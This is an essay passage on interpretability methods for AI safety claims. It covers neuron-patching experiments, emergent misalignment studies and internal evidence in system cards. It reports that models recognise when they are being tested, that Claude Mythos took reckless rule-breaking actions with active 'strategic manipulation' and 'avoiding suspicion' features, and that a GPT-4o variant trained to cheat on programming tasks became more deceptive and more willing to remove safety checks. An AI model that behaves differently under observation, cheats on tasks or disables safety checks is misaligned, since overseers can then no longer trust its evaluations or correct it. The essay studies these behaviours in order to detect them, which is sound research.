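Cammarata's essay on interpretable neurons includes a similar demonstration, which Yavuz describes. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons makes it answer "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves "Scar" at 0.91. The group clearly affects the answer, but Yavuz asked whether 17 neurons would have been enough, or four, or a different four.

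Cammarata's model was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so Yavuz studied three small models from different families. Yavuz tested them on 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer, here Simba, is called the bridge. Although the models recalled nearly all the separate facts, they answered only a little over half of the two-step questions correctly, and their wrong answers were typically the bridge. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly by a clear margin.

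For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, including the empty one. In each test, Yavuz replaced the subset's activations at the last token with those from running the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counted as flipped if the bridge's logit rose above the right answer's.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
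|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answer starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. In 8 of the 28 flipped cases, a single neuron was enough. Flipping the answer to the question about Scar took at least four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the logits and did not check them by generating text.

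Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led the bridge by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, but such a pattern would follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so many disjoint trios exist. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven, and two sets of seven can't be disjoint among 12 neurons. Cases without a disjoint pair may therefore just have too few candidate neurons. A larger pool might contain a pair, even for the question about Scar in Llama and Gemma.

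Yavuz also chose neurons by their individual effects, which would tend to miss groups like the six "an" neurons in Llama, where removing any one has almost no effect. The experiment changed activations only at the last token, so it doesn't cover the earlier tokens where tracing found facts about a subject.

The neurons carry something specific to the question. Patching typically raised the bridge's logit by about 4 and lowered the right answer's by nearly as much. The same 12 neurons typically removed only 9% to 18% of the lead on other questions, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question, so they are unlike the steady neurons that mattered only under zero ablation in Yavuz's first study. But filling them with activations from an unrelated two-step question still removed 85% to 92% of the lead. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer, and only part from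 supplying "Simba".

A successful intervention shows that changing a set of units in a particular way is enough to change the answer. It doesn't show that the set is the only one that can do so, or that the set could produce the right answer alone. Yavuz recommends that researchers also report the model's original lead, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and the effect of activations from other questions.

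Two teams could publish lists of neurons for the same answer with no neurons in common, and both lists could pass their tests. The lists contradict each other only if one team claims that changing neurons outside its list will not affect the answer. Patching the other team's neurons would test that claim directly.

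## Choosing the unit for a safety claim

It takes much less evidence to show that some neurons can change a model's answer than to show that no others can. Safety claims differ in the same way. Suppose a developer is worried that a model will give dangerous advice. Evidence from inside the model could support any of four claims:

- Detection: a signal inside the model indicates when it gives dangerous advice.
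- Prevention: changing part of the model stops the advice.
- Mechanism: the model produces the advice by a particular process.
- Absence: the model has no mechanism that would produce the advice.

Good evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for another, so the developer should settle on the claim before choosing the unit.

### Detection, prevention and mechanism

For detection, the signal and the behavior only have to occur together. Almost any unit can supply the signal, even one that has no effect on the behavior. Researchers should fix the signal and its threshold first, then count misses and false alarms on new inputs. False alarms matter most when the behavior is rare. If one response in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of the dangerous responses but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, only about one flag in 100 is correct. Nobody would notice a dangerous response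 that doesn't trigger the signal. For instance, a feature that responds to a menacing tone could miss dangerous advice given in a friendly tone.

A claim to have prevented a behavior has to be tested with an intervention. Researchers measure how often the behavior occurs with and without the intervention, try the same intervention on random units of the same kind, and check what else the model loses. Heads, MLP blocks, directions and features can all serve as the unit, because researchers can remove a unit without understanding it. The claim can still fail if the model has another way to produce the behavior that the test prompts don't trigger.

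An account of the mechanism has to predict the specific results of new interventions, as the two-step account of the Dallas question did, and predict them better than rival accounts. The units must carry information that researchers can identify, so features, directions and groups of neurons suit this claim better than whole heads or blocks. The claim can fail unnoticed when a wrong explanation passes every test, as parasite features can.

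### Why absence is the hardest claim

Researchers can support the other claims by finding one signal, intervention or process that works, but to show absence they have to rule out everything the model could use, on every input that matters.

An SAE alone can't rule out a dangerous mechanism, because the mechanism could be in the SAE's error term even if the average error is small. Suppose a mechanism is active on one input in a million, and accounts for 5% of the variance in the activations on those inputs. Averaged over all inputs, its share is 0.000005%, so an SAE could miss it completely and still explain 99.99% of the variance.

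Neurons and components leave nothing out, but researchers would have to show that no combination of them produces the behavior, and it is hard to rule out a head or block that does many jobs. Learned features are easier to judge individually but leave something out. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this trade-off, but the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed still lost much of its ability without the remainder.

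If ablating a unit has no effect, the unit may still matter. The model may have a backup for it, or may not have used it on the prompts tested. Random testing doesn't solve this problem, because behavior that occurs on one input in a million would take millions of tests to find.

A developer can still make a narrower claim, such as that a particular signal stayed below a threshold on a stated set of prompts. This doesn't show that what the signal is meant to detect is absent.

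### Criteria for choosing a unit

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues argue that the best unit depends on the purpose of the study. They judge units by sparsity (how little of the network an explanation needs), generality (how wide a range of inputs it covers), selectivity (whether it excludes unrelated behavior) and faithfulness to the original model. If the study aims to explain a behavior to people, the units should also be understandable.

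| Purpose | Suggested unit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a behavior without a prior hypothesis | Learned features | They may not be faithful to the model, and someone has to label them |
| Test a hypothesis about the mechanism | Subspaces found by methods such as distributed alignment search | Researchers have to guess the mechanism first, and the search can learn something that the model doesn't contain |
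| Locate or edit a behavior | Neurons, heads or whole layers | Changing them may affect other behavior |

The purposes correspond roughly to the safety claims, though none matches a claim of absence. Learned features can suggest what to monitor, a tested hypothesis can support a claim about mechanism, and a successful edit can support a claim of prevention.

Some of this advice needs qualification. Mueller and colleagues consider neurons poor units for explaining behavior because neurons are polysemantic, but researchers have since disputed how polysemantic they are. The evidence Mueller and colleagues cite on changing behavior is also mixed. In one study, removing SAE features reduced bias more effectively than removing neurons. In another, directions learned from labeled examples steered models better than SAE features did. They also warn that researchers may have to find directions and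 features again after fine-tuning, which would mean repeated work for a developer who updates a model often.

Anyone defending a safety claim also needs to know whether other analysts would reach the same result and whether the model has a backup mechanism. The following tests cover these questions and the more familiar ones.

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Ablate everything outside the account, including error terms, and measure how much of the behavior remains |
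| Specificity | Ablate the chosen units and compare the effect on the behavior with the effect on other tasks |
| Consistency | Repeat the search with new prompts and retrained models, and measure the overlap |
| Agreement between analysts | Let several teams choose their own defensible methods, and count how many reach the same claim |
| Redundancy | Remove the chosen units, then search again for others that produce the behavior |
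| New inputs | Fix the units and thresholds, then test topics and styles that played no part in choosing them |
| Cost | Record the computing time and labor, and how much of the work each model update repeats |

How much each criterion matters depends on the claim. A monitor that checks every response must use little compute and work on new inputs, but it doesn't matter if the model represents the same information elsewhere. Such redundancy matters a great deal for claims about prevention. Agreement between analysts matters most for claims about mechanism, and Mahale's rule for filing claims would make it a formal requirement. A claim of absence needs nearly complete coverage. The criteria sometimes conflict. Li and Subramani found that component circuits were consistent but not specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse.

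### Emergent misalignment as persona features

Emergent misalignment is a good test case because researchers have studied it in several units. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate of malicious answers depended heavily on the questions, with 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48.

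Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for SAE features behind the change in GPT-4o:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer.
2. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their activation rose.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations.
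4. They kept the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", activates in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make that advice more likely.

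The evidence for detection is good. In the main comparison, the change in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The latent also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment didn't appear until the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The researchers treat the rise at 5% as an early warning, but a developer who planned to stop at 5% could just as well call it a false alarm, unless the model misbehaves in a way the test missed.

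This was also an easy case, as the researchers acknowledge, because they already knew what the misbehavior was and a grading model could recognize it. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to pick them out from the rest.

Low activation of the toxic persona latent would not show that a model is safe either, because the model could have become unreliable in another way. Steering GPT-4o with this latent made it recommend more illegal actions but not state more falsehoods, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent did produce falsehoods. Different training data led to different mixtures of misbehavior, none of which matched a single latent.

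Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They chose about 30 candidate features per model based on the features' descriptions. About a fifth of these could make an aligned model misaligned, while random features from the same pool almost never did. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

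The rise in a feature's activation did not predict how strongly the feature steered the model, so the best feature to monitor may not be the best one to remove. A feature's power to cause misalignment also did not predict its power to suppress it. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to correct misaligned models across all the training topics, although another Gemma 2 feature brought the misalignment rate close to 1%. Detecting a behavior, causing it and preventing it therefore need separate tests, even when the unit is the same.

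Three of the four effective Llama features had also appeared in an earlier study by Arditi and Chen. Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for that model, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two studies had used separate SAEs. The two teams agree on which latents matter in one dictionary, but another dictionary might divide the same information differently.

### Emergent misalignment as a shared direction

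Also in 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for a single direction for misalignment. As Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report, they took the difference between a misaligned model's average activations on its misaligned answers and on its aligned ones. Adding this direction made the original model misaligned, and removing it made many other misaligned models more aligned. This is evidence that removing the direction can help prevent misaligned behavior, even in models that the researchers did not use to find it. It is weaker evidence that the direction captures the mechanism, because a difference between averages can include tone and subject matter as well as whatever causes the behavior.

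Nadaf's method addresses part of this problem. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing them as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including medicine and code, and found that the four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

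When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. This is strong evidence that the intervention prevents misalignment from forming in this model. But removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned reduced misalignment by only about a third, so the results don't show that a misaligned model relies on the subspace for most of its bad answers.

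The control is incomplete because it matched the number of dimensions but not how much of the activation the subspace carries. The intervention also had a major drawback, since the model no longer learned to give the narrow bad advice either. That may be welcome for bad advice, but it means Nadaf did not separate broad misalignment from the task.

The exact form of an intervention can greatly change its effect. Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing a persona direction during training also reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes. But when they steered a 7B model away from the direction instead of removing it, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that steering pushes the model past zero along the direction, so the model learns to counteract the push during training.

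Nadaf also devised a useful test of whether an edit has removed a disposition. Nadaf edited a model's weights so that they could no longer write to the subspace directly, then measured how strong a push to the activations was needed to produce misalignment. Removing the disposition should have made a stronger push necessary, but the same push was enough, and about 97% of the subspace had formed again. A developer who checked only that the edit went through might have reported that the problem was gone.

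### Rank-one adapters and attention heads

Researchers often fine-tune a model by leaving its weights fixed and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. A rank-one adapter is the smallest kind. It reads one direction from the activations and writes one direction back:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter on one weight matrix could make a model broadly misaligned, so a very small change can be enough. Deleting the adapter restores the original model, which makes preventing the behavior trivial in this case, but larger fine-tunes may not work the same way. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that Soligo's team found that different rank-one adapters in the same model may specialize in different kinds of misalignment.

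Turner and colleagues also reported a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training, which suggested a possible warning sign. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a sharp turn at about step 200 but none in the later phases, and such turns did not consistently match changes in the model's behavior, so they are an unreliable warning sign.

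Their experiment also raises a question about retraining as a remedy. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even after further training on risky examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had reported that 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1%. Rao's result does not refute theirs, because the data were different, but controlling for length would make their result more convincing.

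In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They ranked heads by how far each one moved the original model toward a misaligned direction, so the heads and the direction belong to the same explanation. Three heads were among the top five in every version. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model.

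| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, so the drop in misalignment wasn't just a result of damaging the model. This supports a claim of partial prevention, though only on nine prompts. Inserting the five heads into the original model moved it only 22% to 52% as far in the misaligned direction as the full fine-tune did. MLP blocks, which the search did not include, might account for some of the rest.

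Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between versions. On average, the replacements recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference between two fixed answers. The heads therefore seem to do similar work in all three versions. Since all three versions started from the same model, we don't know whether training another model would produce a similar set of heads.

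### A stronger persona or weaker safeguards

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an alternative to the persona account. It argues that narrow fine-tuning weakens internal structures that had kept the model's behavior safe on many topics. Its evidence is an overlap between directions associated with insecure code and with toxic text. If the same direction suppresses both, fine-tuning that weakens it for code would also make toxic text more likely.

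Many of the interventions can't distinguish these accounts, because suppressing a bad persona and restoring a safeguard could both reduce misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found evidence of both. Fine-tuning strengthened features for manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant, and steering with features from either group could reduce misalignment. Steering toward a less closely related trait could also reduce it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned Llama model toward honesty cut its misalignment rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, but this doesn't show that a lack of honesty caused the misalignment.

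Two results favor the persona account. First, supervised fine-tuning produced about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training as in the ordinary version, although the model without safety training should have had fewer safeguards to weaken. That model already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but it mostly behaved well, so it may have had other safeguards from pretraining. Second, Nadaf removed only the part of the persona subspace perpendicular to the direction for the model's assistant identity, and misalignment still fell to 0.0%.

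The reverse experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could hold the proposed safety directions at their original strength during fine-tuning without constraining the persona subspace. Misalignment should not appear if weakened safeguards are the cause, but it should still appear if a stronger persona is enough.

Predicting misalignment doesn't establish its mechanism either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. Because those activations were recorded before fine-tuning, they can't reflect what it changed. They may indicate which questions leave the most room for a bad answer, which is useful for choosing test questions.

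### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 cards use evidence from inside the model alongside behavioral tests, partly because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, even when it did not mention this in its written reasoning.

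Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 describes an experiment on whether the model's good conduct depends on recognizing that it is being tested. The researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested and reran tests for misconduct and deception. Mowshowitz quotes the result as "modest increases" in some kinds of behavior. A small increase is reassuring only if the intervention worked, because the model's behavior might also have changed little if it could still recognize tests by another route. Researchers could check this by measuring whether the model can still distinguish test prompts from real ones with those representations inhibited.

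In April, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The methods included an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), notes that such features were active while the model broke the rules. It adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions.

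When a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" is active during an ambiguous action, its activity can help researchers detect manipulation and interpret the action. But researchers write the labels, and the feature might also respond to a novel about spies. To use it as an alarm, they would need to know how often it is active during harmless work. To call it the cause of the action, they would also need to intervene on the feature.

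Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model sometimes takes reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This combines a detection claim (the model represents the action as wrong) with a suggestion about what the model does with that information. A monitor could use the detection claim even if the suggestion were mistaken.

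Behavior can still have the larger influence on a card's conclusions. In September, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the estimated risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document a system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and how they tested it. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also document their evaluations and any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The design description for a high-risk system must cover "the relevance of the different parameters", but the Act doesn't specify a unit of analysis or require a provider to trace a behavior through the network.

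A provider could therefore probably meet these duties without giving a circuit-level explanation. If it does include internal evidence, "we monitored a feature associated with deception" and "the model has no mechanism for deception" would both fit under a heading about the system's logic. To compare filings, a regulator would have to ask each provider which claim it was making and request the results of tests of that claim.

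### True units, useful units or behavior

Some researchers think the field should keep looking for the units a network really uses. The best argument for this is that claiming a model lacks some behavior requires listing everything it might do, and nobody can do that without a complete and meaningful set of parts. Sharkey's case for parameter decomposition reflects a similar view. But the results on dictionary size and on the many explanations of small networks suggest there may be no single right set of units. Even if one exists, developers have to make decisions about current models before anyone finds it.

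Mueller and colleagues take the pragmatic view that researchers should choose the unit that suits the task. The work on emergent misalignment supports this view. Features helped researchers decide what to look for, directions worked well for interventions, and heads showed which parts of the network contributed. But somebody has to specify the task, and a unit that works well for a known problem may not help with one nobody has thought of.

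Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that people can reduce something as complex as a large model to an understandable mechanism. They recommend starting from a model's overall behavior and its broad, distributed representations instead of its smallest parts. This is sound for many decisions, because users care about how often a model does harm, and behavioral tests measure that directly, without a dictionary or an alignment map. Their position is mainly an objection to detailed circuits, and it allows some internal evidence, such as a shared direction.

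Behavioral tests can miss problems too, especially if a model can recognize the tests or if nobody has written the right one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks, and it scored 0% on their main test for misalignment. Further tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks, but the researchers first had to think of running them. The toxic persona latent was also more active in this model, which could have given them a reason to look.
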